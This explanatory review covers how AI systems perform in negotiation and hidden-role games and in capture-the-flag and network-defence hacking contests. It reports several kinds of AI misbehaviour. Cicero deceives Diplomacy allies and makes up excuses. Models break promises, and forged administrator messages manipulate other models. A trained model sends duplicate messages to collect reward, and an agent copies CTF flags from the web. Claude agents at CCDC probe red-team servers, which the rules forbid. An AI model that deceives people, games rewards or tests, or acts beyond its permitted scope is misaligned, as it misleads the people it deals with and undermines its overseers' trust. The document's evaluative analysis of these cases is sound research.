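In 2022 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, built a Diplomacy program called Cicero. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it combined a planning program with a language model. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and had trained on 12.9 million messages from human games. Whenever Cicero sent or received a message, it updated its plan, and it wrote each message in four steps:

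1. It predicted what every player would do, given the board and its own conversations with them.
2. It chose its own best move in response. It also chose a move for the player it was writing to, one that the player might plausibly make and that would help Cicero.
3. The language model wrote several possible messages to fit these planned moves, which the researchers call "intents".
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the intents or would hurt Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack to its target.

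At the end of the turn, Cicero played its latest plan.

The predictions had to take account of what people say without trusting it blindly. A program that only imitates human games is easily misled by conversation, while one trained only by self-play can settle on conventions that human allies don't follow. Cicero's planning method, piKL, is a compromise. It assumes that each player picks the strategy π that maximises

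u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the player's expected result, and τ is the strategy that a model trained to imitate human players predicts from the conversation. KL measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the weight on that departure. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the solution gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

Suppose an ally has promised not to attack, and the imitation model therefore puts the chance of an attack at 10%. Attacking would gain the ally 1 point. With λ = 5, piKL raises the predicted chance of an attack only to 12%. With λ = 0.5 it rises to 45%, and with λ = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. The smaller λ is, the more the prediction depends on what would gain the ally the most points, and the less on its promise.

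Cicero used a smaller λ when choosing its own final move than when predicting other players' moves. As a result, its own messages restricted its moves much less than other players' messages influenced its predictions.

### Forty games in an online league

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second of the 19 who played at least five.

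These opponents had little chance to adapt to Cicero. The league hid usernames during games, and Meta did not tell players which games included an AI. The average opponent played Cicero about three times. The league shows that Cicero was strong against people who weren't looking for its weaknesses, as the anonymous ladder games showed for AlphaStar.

### Tactics or talk?

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves. It did not model how a message might affect its relationships with other players later in the game.

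*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero's social skills more directly. Two to four humans played in each of 24 games, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The humans knew they faced an AI, but not which players it controlled. Cicero won 20 games. That result is good but less lopsided than it sounds, because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win.

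To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the humans to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. A program translated messages into moves. It counted persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that they hadn't planned. It counted a broken commitment whenever a player agreed to a move but didn't make it.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
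|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Humans were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other humans. Some of that difference may come from distrust of machines, because players got fairly good at telling which opponents were Cicero. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of those from humans. The figures for broken commitments are much less reliable than those for persuasion, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real.

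Cicero was also harder to persuade than the human players. This trait helps protect a player from lies, but it may also have made Cicero miss some good offers.

In another 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had seven copies of Cicero play one another, with only three able to send messages. These three sent either normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained them an estimated 0.2 more supply centers than random ones, which is within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. These games suggest that Cicero's strength came mainly from tactics, though they can't show how people would treat a Cicero that sent random messages.

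Meta's results in Diplomacy without talk support the same conclusion. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes Diplodocus, a program that played this version in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising AI behavior, calls Diplodocus's play superhuman and quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. Zijlstra copied Diplodocus's habit of seizing easily defended areas instead of protecting its home territory, and kept pace with the program for much of one tournament.

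### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". They trained the language model to match messages to moves on examples where the human player seemed to be telling the truth. When experts reviewed 126 situations, 93% of Cicero's messages matched its planned moves before filtering.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes Meta's description. It defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth, a definition that does not require the AI to have beliefs of its own. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, a technical failure took Cicero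 offline for ten minutes, and it claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Zijlstra's account suggests how a system built for honesty could mislead people. Once Cicero had decided to attack an ally, every honest message about its plans would have hurt its position, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero went silent. On the next turn it often apologised for not seeing the ally's message in time. Players frequently accepted this excuse and kept working with Cicero.

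Much of the disagreement is about what counts as honesty. Meta's methods tried to make each message match Cicero's plan at the time of writing, but the plan could change after every message, and nothing required Cicero to do what it had said it would. The plan also didn't cover claims about anything other than moves, such as girlfriends and missed messages. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe, whatever its designers intended. Cicero meets that test, which seems the right one for players who lost territory because they believed its messages.

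How often and how deliberately Cicero deceived people is less clear. Park and colleagues argue that it can't simply have changed its plan for England, because it had already planned the attack with Germany. But its plan may have switched back and forth between the two conversations. Park and colleagues also chose their examples because they showed deception, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common deception was. Wongkamjan and colleagues' counts suggest that Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did.

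A program that cannot talk can still deceive through its moves. In a game against Zijlstra, Diplodocus seized one of his home territories, then repeatedly used its units to support his, which looked like an offer of peace. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

### General language models at Diplomacy

General language models can now play Diplomacy without special training, but the published tests from 2025 and 2026 pit them against other models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Surviving to the end was worth 25 points, with more for supply centers and for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, Kimi K2 came second with 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4. All these models are now old,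 and between 6% and 14% of their orders broke the rules.

Some of the models' weakness was passivity. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand constant attack, Devstral-Small won 9 games out of 10, up from 3.

The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether four of the models kept their promises. The models broke between 35% and 51% of them on average, and between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's unit. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes rather than deceit, because models often got support orders wrong.

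Good relationships did not always lead to higher scores. The other players stayed on friendly terms with o3 even when it had a large army, but not with Kimi K2, yet the two models scored about the same. When Duffy and colleagues removed negotiation, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. They suspect that o3's friendships had made it reluctant to take territory from allies. The sample is small.

The researchers tested the models' resistance to deception only narrowly. Turkey had one round of negotiation to win over the other powers, which were all hostile and all played by Mistral-Small. Lies improved relations in 11% of attempts, and appeals to reason, empathy or fairness did worse. Forged commands from an administrator worked in 31%. Mistral-Small is a small model, and stronger ones may be harder to fool.

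Reinforcement learning can improve a language model's play. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies two attempts to train Qwen3-235B, which together cost about $30,000. One run improved. The other stalled because the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* gives figures for what appears to be the successful run, in which the model played short games as France against six copies of Grok 4 Fast. France starts with three supply centers. Over 25 updates, the model's average rose from 3.9 to 4.9.

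Good Start Labs did not test the trained model against new opponents, so the model may have learned only how to beat Grok. Some of what it learned was also useless for diplomacy. Training gave a small reward for each message sent while players were planning their moves, and Yan and colleagues found that the model began sending duplicates. It also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, although these brought no reward.

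### Lying and detecting lies in Werewolf

In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, a few players are secretly on a team of werewolves. Each night they eliminate another player, and each day everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes somebody out. Researchers can measure deception and detection separately, because the werewolves win by lying while the other players have to identify them.

Google added Werewolf to its Game Arena in February 2026, with models playing both sides. According to Kelly, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places. But the models played only other models, so the ranking doesn't measure how well they would play against people.

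A model can be better at one side of a game than the other. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rated ten older or smaller models on each side of six games with hidden teams. In The Resistance, where spies try to sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten against the spies but only average as a spy. Qwen2.5-3B was average as a spy and the worst against the spies. In most of the six games, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for hidden opponents.

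*CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that werewolves won far more often than villagers whichever language model played, and attributes this mainly to the models' difficulty judging incomplete information. However, werewolves know who everyone is, which gives them an advantage even when all players are equally skilled.

People are also bad at detecting lies. In the Diplomacy games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, humans sent one another 45 messages that they privately marked as lies, and the recipients spotted five. Recipients suspected about 7% of all messages from humans, so they would have caught about three lies by picking messages at random. Analyzing the tactics behind a message may work better than reading its wording. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses part of Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

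It is still unclear whether language models lie better than people. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games and guess the two mafia members. It named at least one correctly in 52% of transcripts from GPT-4o games and 59% from human games. They conclude that the AI players were better deceivers, but with only 35 AI games and 28 human ones, the gap could easily be luck. The AI players' messages were also about 18 times as long, and no human tried to catch them.

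Training can improve both abilities, but one experiment suggests that detection carries over better to new opponents. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate winning play by stronger models, then trained by reinforcement learning on three hidden-team games against Gemma-3-27B. Its win rate in those games rose from 33% before any training to 81%. The table shows what reinforcement learning added, averaged over those three games and three others the model had not trained on.

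| Task and opponent | Win rate before reinforcement learning | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden players, against Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding hidden players, against an unfamiliar model | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, against Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, against an unfamiliar model | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model got much better at hiding from Gemma but no better at hiding from the unfamiliar opponent, Qwen3.8-27B. It had probably learned Gemma's particular weaknesses, much as an exploiter would. These results come from the main training run, but in a repeat, the improvement on unfamiliar games disappeared as training went on.

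### People against language models at So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players capture piles of chips and eliminate one another, and nobody can win without betraying someone. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), a web page about an informal study, reports on online games in which one member of the public played against three AI players.

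Humans won 535 of 605 completed games (88.4%). If all players were equally skilled, each would win 25%. The human win rate stayed between about 87% and 91% whether games were short or long. None of the AI players was the strongest model available at the time. Two were Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, and four were open-weight models: Kimi K2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B.

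The players chose to take part, and they finished only about a tenth of the games they started. The study argues that people didn't quit because they were losing, since 98% of those who left after playing at least one turn did so before anyone had been eliminated. But a player can be losing long before anyone is eliminated, so the true win rate could be lower.

In earlier games among AI players, Gemini 3 Flash had been an effective deceiver. It offered to keep other players' chips safe in an "alliance bank", then announced that the bank had closed. It won 70% of the longest games against other models but only 3.7% of its games against people. Humans won 88.4% of those games, which would have left three equally good AI players with about 3.9% each, so the drop doesn't show that people saw through Gemini's lies.

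The AI players failed worst at choosing whom to attack. When they captured a pile, they eliminated chips or players belonging to another AI 86% of the time. Random targeting would give about 67%, because two of each AI's three opponents were AIs. The human could wait while the AIs weakened one another. An alliance against the human, who kept winning, would have helped all three AIs, but they seldom seem to have formed one that worked.

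In 12 games, people tried to win by typing commands into the chat, such as orders for the AI players to forget their earlier instructions. None of the AI players obeyed, but the humans still won all 12 games.

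## Capture-the-flag hacking contests

AI has done much better against people in hacking contests than in negotiation games, partly because most hacking contests have no opponent who reacts.

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams search for "flags", secret strings of text that the organisers hide behind deliberate security flaws. Most contests use the jeopardy format, which *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes. Every team gets the same challenges, each with a description, some files and sometimes a connection to a running program. A team finds the flaw, uses it to recover the flag and submits the flag for points. Harder challenges are worth more points, and speed often breaks ties. Common categories include cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does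 without its source code.

In a jeopardy contest, challenge authors think like adversaries, but they finish their work before the contest starts. If an agent's first twenty attacks fail, it can try a twenty-first on the same program, whereas a real defender might have noticed and locked it out. Nobody attacks the contestants either, unlike in the attack-defence format, where teams attack one another's systems while protecting their own. A high rank in a jeopardy contest is therefore much stronger evidence of skill at hacking than of skill against an opponent who adapts.

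### DARPA's two contests for machines

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests for automated hacking systems, but the systems attacked each other only in the first. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes that contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016. Seven systems, none of which used a language model, received programs they had never seen. Each system had to find flaws, attack its rivals' services and repair its own. A system could lose points if a repair broke its service, so it couldn't win by switching off everything suspicious.

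A system called Mayhem won a hacking contest against six other machines. techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale* reports that Mayhem pulled ahead in the tenth of 95 rounds and finished with a clear lead, even though it broke down and scored zero in several later rounds. No people took part, so the win shows only that Mayhem was better than the other machines.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, had no such attacks. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven systems searched 54 million lines of code for them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost per task was about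 $152.

These percentages combine the results of all seven systems, counting a flaw if any one of them found it, so the best single system may have found far fewer than 86%. The contest also had no rival looking for ways around the patches, and a patch can pass automated checks but still leave an opening for a determined attacker. DARPA's 2025 contest used more realistic software than its 2016 contest, but it was a less realistic test of how systems handle opponents.

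### Mixed results in 2025

In March 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking training, held a jeopardy contest for people and autonomous agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that four of the seven agents each solved 19 of the 20 challenges and placed 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd. The best agent was in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge.

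The organisers had deliberately made it easy for AI to compete. They used only cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine, and they aimed for a difficulty at which one of Palisade's agents would solve about half. (It solved 14.)

A week later, at Cyber Apocalypse, a larger and more varied contest, the best agent, CAI, solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th of 8,129 teams. Shapira treats the drop as evidence of how much the choice of challenges matters. But CAI's developers had switched it off after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, according to *CAI* (2025). Palisade's three agents solved between two and five challenges each. About two-thirds of the challenges required working with external machines, which the agents' software could not do properly.

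An early lead can be misleading too, because the easy challenges go first. Anthropic entered Claude in five jeopardy contests in the first half of 2025:

| Contest | Month | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, aimed at high-school students | March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Palisade and Hack The Box | March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 403 |
| PlaidCTF | April | None | – |
| DEF CON qualifier | April | None | – |
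| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days.

PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier are among the hardest contests in the world, and about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF solved nothing either. In the Palisade contest, the one challenge that no AI team solved was also the hardest for people, with only about 14% of human teams solving it. Claude's failures in these contests look mostly like a lack of skill at difficult hacking, rather than a special weakness that a challenge author exploited.

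### People with AI and people without it

In November 2025, Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to 120 "AI-augmented" teams and 958 human-only teams at the NeuroGrid contest. The AI-augmented teams included people, so the results don't compare AI alone with humans. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI-augmented teams overall solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5%, the ratio was only 1.69, although the best teams with AI worked three to four times faster. One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-augmented team solved 32.

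The 3.2 figure probably overstates how much AI helped, because teams that set up an agent may also be more skilled or more committed. The human win at the top is weak evidence against AI's usefulness, because there were eight times as many human-only teams, so the best of them was more likely to be exceptional. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in concluding that human skill still matters, since it sells training to people.

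Autonomous agents did better against students. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes a system that won a four-hour contest at Florida State University in the same month, scoring 215 points against 205 for the best human team. Only 22 teams solved anything, and most participants had taken the same university course, so the win is weak evidence of how the system would do against professionals.

Tang and colleagues ran a harder university contest, with 17 new challenges and 95 participants, and tested autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, with $96 in model fees. That score would have placed it second overall. It was the best of twelve combinations of model and scaffold, and choosing it after seeing the results makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Performance depended heavily on the scaffold,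 as the same model solved only three challenges with the weakest one.

Many of the students had an AI assistant too, but the agent still beat most of their teams. Tang and colleagues found that the students often limited the assistant by making vague requests and leaving out context. Expert help was more effective. When the agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional guidance, it solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place. Challenges were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, so the two must have been an easy one and a medium one.

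One of them was a program that revealed the flag when the user typed the right password into a window. The agent tried to run it on a system with no display, then used its whole budget trying to fix the display. A person told it to read the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested looking at more of the code. The agent completed the rest of the challenge. The obstacles were an unsuitable test environment and the agent's habit of repeating failed approaches, both of which can arise without an adversary.

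Hack The Box's 2026 contest provides less evidence about cause and effect. Agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75. Agent accounts submitted just 4.2% of all flags, though that figure leaves out any AI that people used through their own accounts. The company acknowledged that its findings don't show that AI made teams perform better (Woollacott, 2026, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*).

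### How agents caught up at easier contests

The annual contest at BSides San Francisco, a security conference, shows progress more clearly because one participant described it in two successive years. In 2025, almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open, but it could solve only easy challenges, and only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), Include Security reports that 16 teams solved every challenge in 2026 and judges that the challenges had not become much easier.

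The top ten teams had automated the whole process. Their software watched for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted any flag they found. The agents solved most challenges within minutes. The winning team, Veria Labs, ran different models in parallel, using a small one for easy challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 for those that needed longer reasoning. Another model shared useful discoveries among them. So many teams had perfect scores that speed decided the ranking, and speed depended partly on how much a team could spend.

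Include Security's player came fifth working alone in 2025, and estimated that the same unaided effort would have placed about 75th in 2026. Using a $100-a-month Claude subscription and a one-line instruction, the player ran agents that solved almost every challenge, but too slowly to finish in the top ten.

Hack The Box's yearly contest showed a similar trend. Two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. The set of challenges also changed, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

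AI models also score highly on tests that laboratories can repeat. The UK's AI Security Institute uses 95 CTF tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Such tests can overstate ability if their solutions are public. Shapira describes an experiment, CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in an older public collection but only 6.3% in five live contests. Some of that drop may reflect harder challenges. But when the researchers gave one agent web search on the public collection, they found 63 cases in its logs where it copied a flag from the internet. New contests avoid this problem, so the BSides results are more convincing than similar scores on old challenges would be.

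### The hardest contests in 2026

In April 2026 Include Security judged that AI still could not solve most challenges on its own at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON's. At the DEF CON contest in August 2025, competitors solved two challenges with major help from language models, but the models were not very useful for the rest. In many contests a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it, so the challenges AI can't solve decide who wins.

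The DEF CON qualifier in May 2026 allowed AI as long as people led the work, so its scoreboard can't show how well an agent would have done alone, whereas Claude's failure the year before did. But CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) gives a detailed account from a Brazilian team of about 73 people, which solved 20 challenges and finished 28th of 686 teams.

One of those challenges consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with internet traffic that pigeons had supposedly carried. The team typed out the strips by hand and found that the administrator's eight-character login code was on a missing piece. A team member noticed that the message still contained a checksum, a number computed from all its contents, including the missing characters. The checksum narrowed the possible codes from about 4.3 billion to 34,800, few enough to try. The calculation required the exact time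 at which the server had sent the message. Two people got the time wrong before an agent worked it out from other timestamps.

Agents were less help with a challenge about a recorded radio signal. The description said the signal came from a system students use to answer quizzes, so the team looked for student identities and answers. When the people ran out of ideas, they had agents try many ways of decoding the signal based on the same assumption, but none worked. Each tone actually stood for one character, and the flag appeared once irrelevant characters were removed. The team considered the challenge badly designed. It also shows that a fixed puzzle can mislead both people and agents even though it doesn't respond to what they do.

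Results from 2026 still favor teams that include people. In July, an autonomous AI reached the finals of Codegate, a major South Korean contest, and placed 18th in the general division. The winners also used AI, and the Korean news report 유 (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, says that the way teams combined several AI models decided who won.

In August, Blue Water, a team of people, won the DEF CON finals, an attack-defence contest, with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797. Georgia Tech, whose students and researchers filled nine places on the team, credits the win to their skill and doesn't mention AI. The result doesn't show how much of the work AI agents did.

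### Authors who adapt, and separate scoreboards

Challenge authors adapt to AI between contests rather than during them. Top players told Include Security that authors increasingly have to anticipate the next model's abilities. Challenges are harder for AI when few solutions to similar ones have been published, or when a program's documentation contradicts its code. Authors seem to be falling behind, at least at the easier events. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, the security firm OtterSec complains that someone can spend months on an original challenge, only for a model released the day before the contest to solve it at the first attempt. The firm has committed $100,000 to keeping contests competitive.

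Organisers have responded in different ways. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans language models entirely because they are "too good at solving CTF challenges". At DEF CON in August 2026, a contest called HalCTF required agents to work autonomously once a run began, according to AI Village's *HalCTF*. Hackfest, a security conference in Quebec, kept separate AI and No-AI scoreboards in its 2026 contest (dax, 2026, *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*).

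Separate scoreboards could help researchers as well as players. When most strong teams use agents, an AI entrant's rank no longer shows how it compares with unaided people. A No-AI scoreboard restores that comparison if both groups attempt the same challenges and the people on it follow the rules.

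## Defending a network against live human attackers

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), a yearly US contest for university students, each team defends a vulnerable computer network against experienced hackers, who see how the team responds and try something else. Jeopardy hacking contests have no opponent who reacts in this way. Anthropic has entered teams of Claude agents since 2025, so AI and people face the same kind of attack on nearly the same network. Most tests of AI defence don't allow this comparison.

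### How the contest works

A team of defenders, called a blue team, earns points by keeping a list of services running and by completing "injects", business tasks that the organisers hand out during the contest. It loses points when the attackers, called the red team, get into its machines and steal data. A team that disconnected everything would be safe from attack but earn no points for uptime.

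qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, describes the western regional of March 2026 from the attackers' side. (qweary is the online name of a red-team member.) The student teams defended ordinary computers, wireless routers, cloud servers, cameras and printers, and on the second day a control panel for a simulated hydroelectric plant. About 30 attackers took part over the two days, working from a stage in full view of the defenders.

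### Four results in fourteen months

| Contest | Date | Claude team's place | Other teams it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier | February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 |
| Western regional | March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Western regional | March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| National final | April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 |

The result from the 2025 qualifier looks the best but is the least informative. Anthropic calls that entry a preliminary experiment and says the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. The qualifier also lasted only eight hours, while the regional that followed lasted 16 and had stronger opposition.

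Some of Claude's problems in 2025 had little to do with the attackers. In the qualifier, the researchers accidentally gave it an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. Late in the day it drifted into quasi-philosophical musing instead of working. At the regional, Claude never got into one server, which greeted every login with an animated aquarium. The animation used up all the text Claude could handle at once, so the software summarised Claude's progress and handed over to a fresh copy, which did not know it had been trying to log in.

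The two regionals are the closest thing to a repeated test, and Claude rose only one place in a year. Its hacking skill probably grew much faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

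However, the one-place rise doesn't show that AI defence progressed slowly, because a defending team can improve a lot without rising in the table if its rivals and attackers improve too. Anthropic gave each student team at the 2026 regional $100 of Claude use and also paid for the attackers to use Claude. The result does show that Claude agents working alone hadn't pulled ahead of students who could ask Claude for help.

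### The 2026 regional, as one attacker saw it

Two Anthropic research fellows entered the AI team, with 30 to 40 Claude agents, in the 2026 regional. The details of how the team played come from one opponent, qweary, who had just built an attack tool on Claude and wanted to show what it could do. qweary could see what the agents did but mostly had to guess why.

By this account, the AI team did worse than most of the student teams at keeping services running and lost more points to attackers. It gained on them through the business tasks. qweary believes the AI team submitted more answers than all the student teams combined, although the organisers judged over half of them nonsensical, made up or incomplete. If qweary's estimate is right and, say, 40% of the answers were usable, the AI team still produced more than three times as many usable answers as the average student team submitted. Every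 team received the same tasks, so the count may include several answers to one task. Fifth place therefore probably overstates how well the agents defended the network.

qweary had also planted an obvious extra account on all of the AI team's machines as a decoy, hoping that the agents would remove it and feel safe while better-hidden access remained. The agents found the decoy and listed it among their successes. qweary thinks the trick worked, which is plausible, but the agents were right to treat the account as hostile, and the story doesn't show whether they searched less carefully afterwards.

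On the second day, the organisers asked each team to print a message. The AI team printed a boastful letter to the red team that included the lines "I do not sleep. I do not take breaks." The team also claimed in the letter to have found the server the attackers were using to control their break-ins. The attackers taunted them in reply, saying that the agents had the wrong server and should look more closely at their own services and files.

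Just after that, another attacker knocked out the AI team's router. When it came back, the agents began restoring services, then started shutting them down again, apparently believing the attackers had compromised them. The agents eventually corrected the mistake, but it took a long time and many services were slow to recover.

qweary blames the message, and language-model agents do often act on text that an opponent has supplied. But the agents had other grounds for suspicion. They had just lost their router, and the attackers really did have hidden access to their machines. Without a record of the agents' reasoning, nobody can tell how much the message mattered. Whatever the trigger, the agents did themselves some of the damage that the attackers wanted to do.

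The agents later began probing the red team's own servers, which the rules forbid, and the organisers had to step in.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The AI team had some clear advantages. Organisers couldn't easily connect it to physical equipment, so in 2025 it didn't have to defend devices such as security cameras, as the human teams did. In 2026 it again didn't have to defend the camera, nor a printer or the power-plant panel. The student teams were also much smaller, with about six members each at the 2026 regional and eight at the national final, where the AI team had as many as 32 agents.

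Other conditions may have worked against it. qweary had studied the weaknesses of AI defenders before the regional and knew which team to test for them. The red team's leader could also raise or lower the pressure on particular teams, so a team's place depended partly on how much attention it attracted, and this team's taunting letters probably attracted a lot.

The attackers' use of AI made the contest harder for everyone. qweary filed over 30 findings on the first day of the regional, compared with five to ten in an entire event before building the tool. That is one person's count, and the network was also larger than at earlier events. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes similar methods at the national final. David Cowen and Evan Anderson, the two attackers it names as facing the AI team, relied so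 heavily on Claude that they sometimes went out for sandwiches while it kept working. Another attacker's agent installed malicious software on the attacker's own machine to find out what the software did.

AI helped the attackers against students as well as agents, so that help doesn't by itself explain why the AI team finished below the best students. It does make the 2025 and 2026 results harder to compare. The assignment of attackers also added noise to the final's results. According to *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (qweary, 2026), the organisers assigned two to four attackers to each team and few of them attacked any other team, so some teams faced tougher opponents than others.

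Human teams made serious mistakes at the final too. One group of attackers posed as organisers on a chat system and got a username and password from the team they were attacking, apparently a student team. qweary's group took control of its target's network within 15 minutes. The students defending that network had left the password of a powerful account where the attackers could read it. But they also found malware that the red team had hidden on every team's network, and removed it before it could do harm. When the attackers activated it, qweary says, nearly every other team's services went down. The students finished sixth, one place above the Claude agents.

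The professional attackers also broke into strong human teams, so a break-in at the AI team is weak evidence on whether AI lags behind people. The placings are more useful. In spring 2026 the agents placed near the middle of the student field, and the best students were clearly better. No team of professional defenders took part, so we can't tell from the contest how far the agents were from expert level. Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

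### AI agents on both sides

Attack-defence contests between AI agents remove the differences in equipment and staffing. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches on Hack The Box's platform. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In each 15-minute match, both sides had one agent defending a machine and another attacking the opponent's identical machine. The researchers counted how often the 46 sides succeeded, using several definitions of success.

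| Outcome | Share of the 46 sides |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

Defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack under the loosest definition of success, and the difference is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.019). But fixing one of a machine's three flaws doesn't protect it, and the advantage disappears under the stricter definitions, which are closer to what a real defender needs.

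Balassone and colleagues see the results as evidence against the common claim that AI favors attackers, but there are too few results to settle the question. The rate of break-ins was 13 percentage points higher than the rate of complete defense, with a margin of error that runs from about 4 points in the defenders' favor to 30 in the attackers'. Some complete defenses also happened only because the attacking agent failed to find a way in.

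Judging by the scores, the agents' biggest problem was keeping their own services up. Of the 23 matches, 12 were draws. In ten of the other 11, the two sides had equal attack scores, so uptime decided the result. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw they were fixing, and lost points when something stopped working. The shutdown at the 2026 regional was similar, but in that case someone had sent the agents a taunt.

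*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports similar matches in which a specialised security model called alias1 played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines. Most of these 20-minute matches also ended in ties. A tie between two AI systems could mean that both defend well or that both attack badly. No people played in either set of matches, so neither shows how AI compares with human defenders.

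### Simulated networks with nobody defending

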